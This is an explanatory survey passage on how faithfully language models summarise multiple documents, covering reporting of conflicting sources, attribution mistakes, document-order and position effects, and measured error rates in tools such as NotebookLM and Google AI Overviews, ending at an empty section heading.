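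Agents do much better when they can find the review a question comes from. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, tested four open-weight agents on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. With the reviews available, the agents averaged between 0.839 and 0.895 out of 1, and got the direction of the effect wrong or left it out in only 3% to 7% of attempts. Their most common fault, in 19% to 33% of attempts, was wording that did not match the certainty of the evidence. In 78% of those answers, the wording was too strong, such as "makes little or no difference" where the evidence justified only "may make little or no difference".

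An agent that finds the review has a much easier job, because Cochrane's authors have already weighed the trials and the agent only has to summarise one document. When Gumus hid the reviews and limited the search to earlier publications, average scores fell to between 0.320 and 0.570.

Part of that drop came from the 40-message limit. In 43 of 160 attempts, the agent was still searching when it reached the limit, so it never gave an answer. Doubling the limit raised two agents' scores by almost 0.3 on the affected questions. The submitted answers averaged 0.56 to 0.64, still well below the agents' scores with the reviews available. Some of the remaining gap was unavoidable, because the scoring rewards a pooled estimate that agents could rarely obtain without the review.

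The two studies found different typical errors when agents had to combine the trials themselves. Jung and colleagues often saw too much certainty. In a sample of 17 poor answers written without access to the review, Gumus found 10 that expressed less certainty than Cochrane and only 2 that claimed too much. The agents and prompts differed, and doctors have not yet checked the grading in *EvidenceAgentBench*. Neither study repeats the test of removing trials from a fixed set, so they do not show whether the newest models would change their conclusions when the balance of evidence changes.

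## Reporting disagreement and keeping track of sources

Readers do not always want conflicting sources combined into one result. If two newspapers disagree about how many people died in an accident, an average of their figures would be absurd. The summary should give both figures and say where each comes from. Suppose a model has to summarise these two invented reports about a warehouse fire in Porto:

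> The Courier: Twelve people died in the warehouse fire, the fire service said.
>
> The Herald: The warehouse fire killed 17 people, according to hospital officials.

The table shows four possible outputs. The last column shows the result of Wan and colleagues' rule, which accepts a sentence if any single document supports it.

| Output | Summary sentence | Faithful to both reports? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
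| Both figures attributed | The fire service said 12 people died, but hospital officials said 17. | Yes | 0 |
| One figure silently chosen | The fire killed 12 people. | No, the Herald contradicts it | 1 |
| Figures swapped | The fire service said 17 people died, but hospital officials said 12. | No | 0 |
| Figures blended | The fire killed about 15 people. | No, neither report says this | 0 |

Only the sentence that gives one report without mentioning the disagreement passes. The accurate sentence fails because it combines the two reports, but it would pass if split into two sentences, one for each source. If the summary named the newspapers instead of the officials, and the articles did not mention their own newspaper's name, a checker could not tell the correct attribution from the swapped one.

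In a single article, the reporter has normally attributed each figure to the person who gave it. When two articles give different figures, the model has to detect the disagreement and keep each figure with its source.

Such conflicts are common. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a study in which searches for 25% of open-domain questions returned contradictory evidence even though the questions were unambiguous. It also cites evidence that models often ignore the contradiction and answer too confidently.

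### Ten articles about one event

Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, built DiverseSumm to test how well models report differences between sources. They took 400 stories from Google News, most from March 2023, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write questions that the articles were likely to answer differently. GPT-3.5 then extracted the answers from each article, and a smaller model grouped answers with the same meaning. A question was valid only if at least 30% of the articles answered it and their answers varied. Automatic filtering and a check by human annotators left 245 stories, each with ten articles. The average story has 2.5 questions, with 3.4 different answers to each.

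Different answers to a question do not necessarily conflict. For example, one answer to why some people would welcome slower AI development is that bad actors will misuse the technology, and another is that AI needs safety limits and regulation. Both can be true, so a summary that omits one is incomplete but doesn't hide a contradiction.

The researchers asked four models to summarise only the diverse and conflicting information and to explain what the different sources said. GPT-4 and Vicuna could not process ten full articles at the time, so the researchers gave them five important sentences from each article. Human annotators judged every summary sentence for faithfulness and checked which of the reference answers the summary included.

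| Model | Input | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Full articles | 98.4% | 35.7% |
| LongChat 7B | Full articles | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | Five sentences per article | 95.6% | 36.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | Five sentences per article | 78.4% | 13.4% |

Even the best models left out almost two thirds of the answers, although nearly all their sentences counted as faithful. The annotators accepted a sentence if at least one article supported it, so a summary could give one death toll without mentioning that other articles gave different ones, and still pass. The coverage score would reflect the missing figures, but it might not reflect figures attributed to the wrong articles, because the guidelines told annotators to ignore any article numbers in the summary.

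GPT-4o's 92.2% on MultiNews was calculated using almost the same rule, so its summaries could have left out every disagreement between the articles and still received that score. Disagreement can therefore make summaries worse without lowering their faithfulness scores, and it may be a poor explanation for the low scores on other sets of documents.

Models covered an answer more often when more of the articles gave it. Models given a few sentences from every article seemed better at including rare answers than models given the full text. This result is tentative, because GPT-4 judged the coverage and its verdicts agreed only moderately with people's. But it makes sense, since taking sentences from every article prevents a model from ignoring one completely.

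All these models date from 2023. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested newer models. Its DiverseSumm prompt included an instruction to report both versions of conflicting casualty figures, with attribution, but the study's ratings don't show how often the models followed that instruction.

### Recognising a conflict and finding it

A summary may omit a conflict because the model never found it. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, tested this with 22,558 pairs of reviews of the same scientific paper, news reports of the same event or political articles on the same topic. A model had to copy out every pair of sentences or clauses that shared information, every pair that conflicted, and everything that appeared in only one text. On average, a pair of texts has about eight shared pairs, two conflicts and nearly 20 statements unique to each text.

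Other language models produced the reference answers. GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral Medium 3.5 proposed shared and conflicting pairs, and a panel of three models voted on each. GPT-4.1 mini then listed the unique statements. In a sample of 120 text pairs, human annotators agreed with 83% of the conflicts and about 95% of everything else.

In a test of 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, Gemma 4 31B performed best overall, with F1 scores of 61.1% for shared information, 48.6% for conflicts and about 76% for unique statements.

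The high score for unique statements is less impressive than it looks, because a model that copied out every sentence would score roughly 75%. An average text has about 33 sentences, of which 19 or 20 are unique. Gemma's results somewhat resemble this strategy, since it found 87% of the unique statements in the first text but only 69% of those it listed were correct. Copying out every sentence would not work for conflicts, which are much rarer.

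Hossain and Karmaker also gave five models two easier versions of the task. In one, the model saw a single pair of statements and judged whether they overlapped or conflicted. In the other, it received all the relevant statements and had to match them. The table shows F1 scores for three of the models.

| Model | Relation | Judge one pair | Match given statements | Extract from full texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
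| Gemma 4 31B | Shared | 89.8% | 67.8% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Conflicting | 87.3% | 74.9% | 48.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | Shared | 89.3% | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | Conflicting | 86.5% | 79.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Shared | 86.6% | 62.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Conflicting | 75.1% | 46.5% | 18.5% |

The researchers conclude that models recognise conflicts fairly well but have trouble finding and pairing the conflicting statements in full texts. Conflicts are harder to find than shared information because similarity is a less reliable guide to them. When the researchers searched the other text for the sentence most similar to each statement, they found the right counterpart for 63.5% of the shared statements but only 37.0% of the conflicting ones.

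Recognizing conflicts may still be part of the problem, because full texts contain many more pairs of sentences to compare. Two texts of 33 sentences each contain over 1,000 possible pairs, and only about two of them conflict. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs would report about ten false conflicts. Qwen3 8B did make this kind of error, since on average only 13% of the conflicts it listed were in the reference answers.

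The researchers' analysis of 300 errors by Gemma also supports this. In 65 of them, the model paired related statements that neither gave the same information nor conflicted. In another 17, it found a correct pair but mislabeled shared information as conflict or the reverse. These errors can occur only in the shared and conflicting tasks, which supplied 150 of the 300, so misjudged relations account for over half of the errors on those tasks. Some other errors, such as copying the right passage with slightly different wording, would not matter in a summary.

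Models can learn the task to some extent. After training on about 17,000 of the text pairs, Qwen3 8B scored 50.8% on conflicts, slightly above the much larger Gemma. But the test covers only conflicts between individual statements in two texts. A set of ten articles contains 45 pairs, and a conflict may become visible only when a reader combines several sentences. The study also leaves out the strongest commercial models.

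### Mixing up the sources

A model may report two findings correctly but attribute them to the wrong papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied such errors in answers to questions about scientific papers. They developed a list of 20 error patterns from 68 answers and tested it with ten other scientists. Each scientist chose three of their own papers and asked nine questions about single papers and three about the whole set.

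The list includes four "synthesis issues", which arise mainly with several papers:

- In a *disjointed response*, the model discusses each paper separately without connecting them.
- In *source confusion*, it attributes information from one paper to another.
- In a *document linking failure*, it cannot connect a method, result or claim to the correct paper.
- In *chronological confusion*, it misunderstands the order of events.

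One answer about four papers described "a central theme in all three papers" but used material found only in the fourth. Other answers attributed one paper's techniques to another paper's experiments.

The ten scientists first commented freely and then went through a checklist based on the error patterns. In their free comments, eight noticed disjointed responses, three noticed source confusion and two noticed document linking failures. With the checklist, two identified source confusion, and one identified each of the other two problems. None reported chronological confusion at either stage.

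These figures count experts, not wrong answers, so they don't give an error rate. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model well behind today's best. The model received up to 60 sentences selected from the papers, and it still mixed up its sources even though each sentence was labelled with the paper's title and section.

Wrong attributions are also easy to miss. Eight experts noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or dates, with the checklist, but only one did without it. These experts were checking answers about their own papers. Someone who reads a summary instead of the papers is much less likely to notice a mix-up between two of them.

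*Where did you get that?* (Conroy and colleagues, 2025) examines attribution for intelligence analysts, who must know the source of anything they report. Experiments from 2023 compared summaries that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from the full text with summaries it wrote by paraphrasing sentences another program had selected from that text. A separate program then searched for three source sentences to support each summary sentence, and annotators judged the matches.

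Paraphrased extracts were easier to attribute on all three datasets. On sets of ten news articles, the annotators found a contradiction between the summary sentence and the linked source text in 5 of 90 judgements (5.6%) for paraphrased extracts and 12 of 90 (13.3%) for ordinary summaries. The comparison is biased towards the extracts because the program had to search only about five selected sentences for them, so the three it returned made up most of the extract. The counts are also small, and the annotators often disagreed about what counted as a contradiction.

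One type of contradiction appeared only in the material with several sources. In summaries of the news articles and of a collection of posts and reports about disasters, some sentences linked to text about a different time, when the facts were different. The model summarised the cyberattack reports one at a time, and those summaries had no such errors. A single report may also cover several months, but it normally explains how the situation changed.

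In such cases, the summary may be correct even though the link is wrong. If the Courier reported 12 deaths in the morning and the Herald reported 17 in the evening, both counts could have been accurate at the time. The summary would then need to give the times as well as the sources, and saying that the sources disagree would be misleading.

### Building a summary from traceable claims

The programs that B and colleagues tested looked for sources after the model had written the summary. CAMS (Claim-Anchored Multi-document Summarization), the system in Guan's *Attributable by Construction* (2026), instead records where each piece of information comes from before any writing begins.

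1. **Extract.** Claude Opus 4.8 divides each document into small claims and copies the exact words behind each one. From the Courier, it might extract "The fire service said the Porto warehouse fire killed 12 people." A program then finds the quotation in the article and stores its position, or drops the claim if it finds no close match.
2. **Group.** The system merges claims from different documents if an entailment checker finds that each implies the other. The merged claim keeps the links to all its sources. The claims about 12 and 17 deaths look similar, but neither implies the other, so they should stay separate.
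3. **Flag conflicts.** A second checker examines similar claims that remain separate, along with claims that share a name or number. It should flag the two death tolls as a contradiction.
4. **Select.** A small trained model scores each group of claims for importance and for how well its quotations support it. The system picks the highest-scoring groups, with a penalty for repetition, and its policy is to present both sides of a conflict.
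5. **Rewrite.** Claude turns the selected claims into sentences and ends each one with markers that lead back to the source passages.

Finally, a checker compares each sentence, and each small fact in it, with the cited passages. If a sentence fails, the system tries to repair it up to twice, and deletes it if it still fails.

In one real example, five articles covered the recall of a contaminated drug. The company said that the impurity came from an outside solvent supplier, while investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. CAMS flagged a contradiction, but a summary that Claude wrote directly from the articles mentioned only the supplier. The two statements may not conflict, because the Ohio plant could have used a contaminated solvent, but a summary should still tell the reader about both.

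Guan compared CAMS with Attribute First, an existing method that selects source passages and then writes from them, and with Claude writing the summary directly.

| | CAMS | Attribute First | Claude directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore on MultiNews | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Claims fully supported by the cited text, according to people | 89% | 82% | 68% |
| Average time for a person to check a claim | 9 seconds | 14 seconds | 31 seconds |
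| Conflicts reported on DiverseSumm | 61% | 22% | 18% |

Most of CAMS's advantage over Attribute First on AlignScore comes from the final check. Without it, CAMS scores 0.86, only 0.01 more than Attribute First. But the check works particularly well with CAMS. When Guan added it to the other two methods, their scores on another faithfulness measure rose only slightly, and their summaries lost coverage.

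The human check is stronger evidence, because AlignScore has disagreed sharply with human raters elsewhere. Three annotators judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system had produced them. They saw only the cited text, so they counted a true claim with a bad citation as unsupported. Claude scored 68%, but some of the other 32% of its claims may therefore be true rather than hallucinated.

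Grouping helps most when several documents report the same fact. Guan tested the systems on 450 statements that at least two documents supported. CAMS identified 64% of the supporting sources, and Attribute First identified 38%. Without grouping, CAMS identified 31%.

On DiverseSumm, two annotators counted a conflict as reported only if the summary gave both sides and linked each to a document that stated it. The result suggests that much newer models still make the omissions Huang and colleagues found in 2023. But CAMS always tries to present both sides, whereas Guan describes the direct prompt only as a request for a summary with citations, so Claude might report far more than 18% of the conflicts if the prompt asked for them.

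CAMS guarantees that every sentence is linked to a source passage, but not that the passage supports it. Guan estimated the remaining errors on samples from MultiNews. About 6% of the extracted claims did not follow from their quotations, even after filtering. In 12%, the system had added a wrong name, time or place while making the claim understandable on its own. The conflict checker missed about a third of the contradictions it examined, and about a fifth of those it reported were false.

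The model can also still swap figures. If one sentence gives both death tolls, its two markers appear together at the end, so they would look the same even if the model swapped the fire service's figure with the hospital's. The final check might catch the mistake, but it relies on another model's judgement. When two sources really conflict, CAMS cannot determine which is right.

The method costs about eight times as much as asking Claude directly and takes 75 seconds per summary instead of 10. A reader makes up for the extra time after checking about three claims, so the method suits legal or medical work better than casual reading. Guan has tested it only on English news.

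## Order, position and number of documents

Anyone who gives a model several documents has to put them in some order, usually an arbitrary one. Lior, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) note in *SEAM* that a document collection has no inherent order. The time of writing may suggest one, but it is not always available and means little for texts such as reviews. The two reports about the Porto fire give the same death tolls whichever comes first, so their order shouldn't affect whether a summary is faithful.

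Wan and colleagues found that rearrangement did more harm to sets of documents than to single articles. We might expect the reverse, because the later sections of an article rely on earlier ones. For example, the results may mention "the second group" without repeating how the methods section described it, so a model could easily misunderstand the results if they came first.

### Moving the most important documents

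The researchers ranked the documents in each set by their similarity to a human-written summary and treated the most similar as the most important. GPT-4o then summarised each set with the important documents at the start, in the middle or at the end. For five documents ranked from 1 (most important) to 5, the middle arrangement was 4-2-1-3-5. They rearranged the sections of single articles in the same way. *MiniCheck* scored each document separately, so the order could affect the summaries but not the scoring.

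| Task | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last | Original order | Order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 0.9 |
| PubMed | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 2.1 |
| MultiNews | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 3.2 |
| MultiXScience | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 8.0 |
| SummHay | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 | 73.5 | 11.1 |

Order sensitivity is the largest change from the score in the original order, so it understates the effect of order on SummHay. The score for the same 100 documents is 62.7% with the important ones first and 84.6% with them last, a difference of 21.9 points.

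For single articles, every rearrangement scored slightly higher than the original order, and the highest-scoring one put the important sections in the middle. The gains are small enough to be due to chance, but nothing suggests that rearranging an article made its summary less faithful.

Chance also affects the comparison between tasks. With the same number of summaries, a score near 70% fluctuates about 1.6 times as much as one near 91%, so MultiXScience would appear somewhat more sensitive to order than the articles even if order had no effect. The standard error of its 8-point drop could range from about 2.5 points, if errors in different sentences are independent, to about 7 points, if every summary is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The drop is probably real, but one run of 100 summaries is not enough to be sure.

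On MultiNews and MultiXScience, the original order unexpectedly scored higher than all three rearrangements. The documents in these sets are originally in random order, so the important ones should appear at the start, middle and end about equally often. If only their position mattered, the original order should score somewhere between the rearrangements.

Document order does not explain why the three multi-document tasks have such different scores. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 22.1 points in the original order and 22.4 to 27.3 points in the other three. But order does change which tasks look difficult. When the important documents come last, SummHay is only 6 points below MultiNews, and only MultiXScience has a very low score.

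A user would rarely rearrange an article's sections before summarising it, but the order of documents in a set may depend on a search engine's ranking or on file names. Any sensitivity a model has to order can therefore affect real summaries.

### Documents in the middle

Wan and colleagues also measured faithfulness at each position in the original order. Most models were more faithful to the beginning and end of the input than to the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". This pattern appeared for single articles as well as for MultiNews.

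There were several exceptions. On MultiXScience, which has short abstracts, models mainly favoured the first document. On SummHay, Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to the middle, whereas GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to it. Gemini's average score was lower than theirs, however. The Mixtral models favoured the opening sections, and the curve for DiverseSumm was nearly straight.

For single articles, the dip may come from the content rather than the position. The middle of a research paper often contains detailed methods and results, which are easier to get wrong than an introduction. This would explain why moving the important sections to the middle did no harm. Randomly ordered sets are better evidence for a position effect, because any kind of document can end up in the middle.

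A summary can also neglect a document without misreporting it. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 40 groups of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each group in all six orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. Its summaries resembled the first article more closely than the other two. Position accounted for about 7% of the variation in similarity for the supportive and neutral articles and 4% for the opposing ones.

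Ma found that an article's position had no significant effect on scores from SummaC, the faithfulness checker. But the test compared the whole summary with one article at a time, so an accurate sentence about the second article would lower the summary's score against the first. The test therefore cannot show whether order changed the summaries' faithfulness to all three articles together.

Summaries of single texts also slightly favor the beginning. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), average similarity between summary and source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning of the text and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle.

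### Adding documents one at a time

Wan and colleagues tested how faithfulness changes with the size of the input by having models summarise one document, then the first two, then the first three and so on. They scored each summary against the documents the model had been given for it. They left out SummHay because of the cost.

The results differed by task. On MultiXScience, faithfulness fell as the number of abstracts grew. On ArXiv and PubMed, it fell at first and then recovered as the researchers added more sections. On MultiNews, it rose steadily for most models. The researchers suggest that models may "switch modes" once the input reaches a certain length and concentrate on the later documents.

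The scoring rule alone could produce some of the increase, because an extra document can turn a failing sentence into a passing one but never the reverse. This effect should be strongest when documents repeat each other, as news articles about one event do. Each added document also made the input longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of the number of documents.

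Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) varied input length on its own in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They placed a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked six open models questions about the passage. The input filled between 6% and 100% of each model's context window. When it filled no more than half the window, models did worst with the passage in the middle. With longer inputs, placing the passage at the beginning no longer gave an advantage, and accuracy was highest for passages near the end.

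This explanation fits the result on SummHay, where GPT-4o scored best when the important documents came last, since SummHay's 88,000 words take up most of the model's 128,000-token window. It does not explain the recovery on ArXiv and PubMed, because those articles fill well under a tenth of that window.

Most of the position effect in this experiment came from models failing to find the passage. When they could answer a simple question about its content, they also answered 72% to 82% of the reasoning questions correctly, and position made much less difference. When they could not, they got 35% to 52% of the reasoning questions right. A single long report would cause the same difficulty, because the model would still have to find the relevant part.

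Length cannot explain why MultiXScience, with its short inputs, has the second-highest order sensitivity. *Stable-RAG* (2026) describes an order effect that requires several documents. The researchers gave models a question and five retrieved documents, kept the one with the answer in the same place and changed the order of the other four. Reordering those four could cause a model to hallucinate, even though the input length stayed the same. For the Qwen3 models, this happened more often when the document with the answer came later.

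### Errors near the end of a long summary

Position within the summary also matters. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied single documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens from Wikipedia, ArXiv, PubMed and GovReport, a collection of US government reports. They asked four models for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the source's length. A language model split each summary sentence into small facts, and an entailment checker tested whether the source supported each one.

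The researchers divided each summary into five equal parts and compared the last part's score with the average of the other four. The table shows the results for long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns of scores are for sources of 8,000 tokens, and the last column averages the drop over all eight source lengths.

| Source | First four fifths | Last fifth | Average drop, all lengths |
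|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 76 | 67 | 8.3 points |
| ArXiv | 82 | 73 | 6.0 points |
| PubMed | 79 | 67 | 8.2 points |
| GovReport | 86 | 80 | 5.4 points |

The last part scored lower than the average of the others for all four collections at every source length. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 7B also became less faithful towards the end. Mistral 7B was an exception, with an average drop of less than 1 point in its long summaries of Wikipedia articles.

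Yang and colleagues describe the problem as more severe in long summaries. For Llama, the difference is modest, with an average drop of 7.0 points in long summaries and 5.4 in short ones. Source length had little effect.

The decline does not seem to be a normal feature of summaries. In human-written summaries of news articles, faithfulness dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, while Llama's summaries of the same articles kept getting less faithful. The researchers suspect that as models write, they attend more to their own text and less to the source. When writing its last sentence, Llama gave much more weight to the earlier parts of its own summary than Mistral did. This is only a correlation in two models, but it fits the difference in their errors.

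Some of the decline could come from the checker, because it looks for support in one piece of the source at a time and closing sentences often generalise about the whole text.

Belem and colleagues found a similar decline in summaries of several documents, so the problem affects both single documents and sets. It could still make sets look worse if their summaries were longer. But in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, MultiNews had the longest summaries of the four tasks with newly generated summaries, and it scored highest.

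### What one test run hides

Document order is one of several arbitrary choices in a test. *SEAM* measures how much these choices matter by running each test ten times. Each run draws a new document order, one of 20 instruction wordings, three worked examples and their order, and up to 100 test cases. Lior and colleagues tested seven open models on six multi-document datasets, three of which involve summarisation.

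The most relevant of these is FuseReviews, in which a model must combine highlighted passages from eight reviews of the same business. Its score measures faithfulness and coverage together. The other two summarisation datasets use ROUGE, which measures word overlap and is a poor guide to faithfulness.

| Model | Average score on FuseReviews | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.5 | 1.7 |
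| Llama 3 70B | 76.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.9 | 1.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.7 | 5.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 65.0 | 2.4 |

A single run could easily have given Mixtral 8x7B a score of 60 or 71. It could also have reversed the ranking of the two Mixtral models, whose averages are less than a point apart. A reader who saw only one run would not know that Mixtral 8x7B's score was much less stable than Llama's. Each score in the comparison by Wan and colleagues has the same limitation, since it comes from one prompt and one set of examples.

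*SEAM* changes document order and all its other conditions at once, so it cannot show how much of the variation comes from order alone. It also has no single-document tasks for comparison. Summarisation scores varied less than scores for question answering or for linking mentions of the same person or event. The researchers think this is because the other tasks require a strict output format, where a small error can lower the score a lot.

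They also found no correlation between a model's score and input length on any dataset, and concluded that the main difficulty is combining information from several documents. The low score on the short MultiXScience sets is consistent with this, but the finding is based largely on measures other than faithfulness.

### Attempted remedies

Wan and colleagues tried several ways to make GPT-4o equally faithful to every part of the input. The simplest was to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to pay special attention to the articles at the top, in the middle or at the bottom.

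Prompts about particular positions helped somewhat. In the reported results, prompts about the top or bottom made summaries more faithful to documents in those positions, and the prompt about the middle raised faithfulness to the middle document on ArXiv and DiverseSumm. But GPT-4o did not follow these instructions reliably. The prompt about the top worked best for the middle on PubMed, and the prompt about the bottom worked best for the middle on DiverseSumm. A user would also need to know in advance which documents the model was likely to misreport.

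Three more elaborate methods lowered faithfulness on every dataset tested:

- **Merging partial summaries.** The model summarises each document separately and then combines the summaries, either two at a time or all at once.
- **Updating a running summary.** The model summarises the first document and revises that summary after reading each new one.
- **Combining different orders.** The model summarises the documents in every possible order, which means 120 summaries for five documents, and then merges the results.

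Using a running summary as a remedy can replace one bias with another. At each step, the model tended either to keep its existing summary or to concentrate on the newest document. On three datasets, some documents in between had no matching summary sentences.

The paper does not establish why the other two methods failed. One possible reason is that the model writes the final version from earlier summaries instead of the documents, so it can repeat their errors and add new ones. The researchers also say they did not tune their prompts rigorously.

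Merging worked much better for Yang and colleagues, who cut 7,000-token Wikipedia articles into pieces of about 2,000 tokens, had Llama 3.1 8B summarise each piece and merged the results. The drop in faithfulness in the last fifth of the summary shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0, and the average over all five parts rose from 72 to 77. Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller than GPT-4o, and its summaries were several times as long. Merging may therefore help a small model write a long summary but harm a stronger model's short one.

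### Position effects in newer models

The 2026 tests use questions with short answers, so they measure whether newer models still have trouble with position but not how faithful their summaries are. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some trouble with position. It shows that the structure of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, favours the beginning and end of the input even before training. In its experiment, the relative disadvantage of the middle grew during training.

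The effect of a document's position can be small. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, whereas earlier research had found a drop of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Most models still did slightly better when the answer was near the beginning or end. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

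The two DeepSeek models tested in this way performed more evenly when they reasoned at length before answering. The researchers examined 65 questions on which extended reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In 38% of them, the model without extended reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. Extended reasoning may therefore help with conflicts between sources as well as with position.

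The other 19 documents were chosen at random, which probably made the right one easy to recognise. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long inputs, still found the lowest accuracy in the middle when models had to identify missing words or paragraphs. For missing sentences, most models did best in the middle, but the researchers attribute this to superficial clues such as repeated words.

Position can matter far more when the surrounding text resembles the relevant part. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long input and filled the rest with similar problems. When the filler was solved problems and the input was 64,000 tokens long, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the target problems at the end but only 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 32 points lower in the middle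 than at the end, while the newer DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models stayed within 4 points of their scores at the end.

When the filler problems had no solutions, all four newer models did worse on problems in the middle, by 16 to 56 points. In the older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% at the end. The drop in the middle may partly reflect confusion about which problem to solve, which a summariser does not face. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their normal accuracy.

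## Where model summaries can be relied on

In most tests so far, researchers chose the documents and knew in advance what a good summary should contain. Three studies have counted errors in products that people already use to draw on many documents: chatbots with uploaded files, Google's search summaries and a hospital record system. Their headline error rates are 30%, 11% and 12%, but each study counted something different.

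### A reporter's collection of documents

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) imitated a small investigative project. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. The questions ranged in scope from the main arguments for a ban to the arguments in one court case, with testimonies, data and page numbers. Each tool answered every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

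One of the researchers read all 40 responses sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 12 of them.

| Tool | Responses | Responses with a hallucination | Average number in a faulty response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

The paper prints the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini the other way round, which must be a slip because ChatGPT gave only ten responses. The counts in the table add up to 36 hallucinations, which fits the paper's statement that the five worst made up 14% of them.

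The researchers credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower rate. They may be right, but the sample is small. If all three tools were equally reliable, a gap this large between NotebookLM and the other two would still appear about 15% of the time.

Hagar and colleagues do not break the results down by number of documents, but they report that ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on one of the five questions at every collection size. That question asked for the similarities or differences between a Supreme Court decision and a *Washington Post* article about the case, both of which were in every collection. It accounted for five of the two tools' ten faulty responses. On the other four questions, both tools had an error rate of 25%. The problem appeared even with ten documents, so the difficulty may lie in the comparison itself, although one awkwardly worded question is weak evidence for that.

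The tools seldom invented names or figures. More often, they described a document in ways its text did not support, for instance by claiming that an article was "written for a general audience". They also stated attributed opinions as facts, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. The researchers rated half of the hallucinations as moderate and five as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

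A reader who checks only names and numbers would miss most of these errors. Hagar and colleagues suggest asking whether the document makes the argument or only mentions the topic, and who made each claim. A few responses contained invented quotations, which are easier to catch because a search for the quoted words finds no match.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results, with links to the pages they draw on. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 by running trending searches. The median overview cited eight pages. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into small claims and compared each with the text of all the cited pages.

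| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, directly or in broader terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Not addressed by any cited page | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS. |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (The source describes a loop around it without entering orbit.) |
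| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. (One page gives 2023.) |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Grok was given all the pages together, so a claim that drew on two of them could pass, unlike in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. Two human annotators reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98, including every verdict that a claim was unsupported.

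The true error rate is probably lower than 11%, because the researchers could not always check the text that Google had used. They did not download pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, had support, compared with 95% in health.

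Only about one eighth of the unsupported claims came from visible disagreement between sources. Most of the others did not appear on any cited page. This may partly reflect the searches, since over a third of the overviews were about sport, where readers usually want a score or a date. The study is much less informative about questions that require weighing evidence.

Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of a cited site had little to do with whether the claim matched its content, so readers still need to open a link to a respected newspaper to check the claim.

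### Patient records

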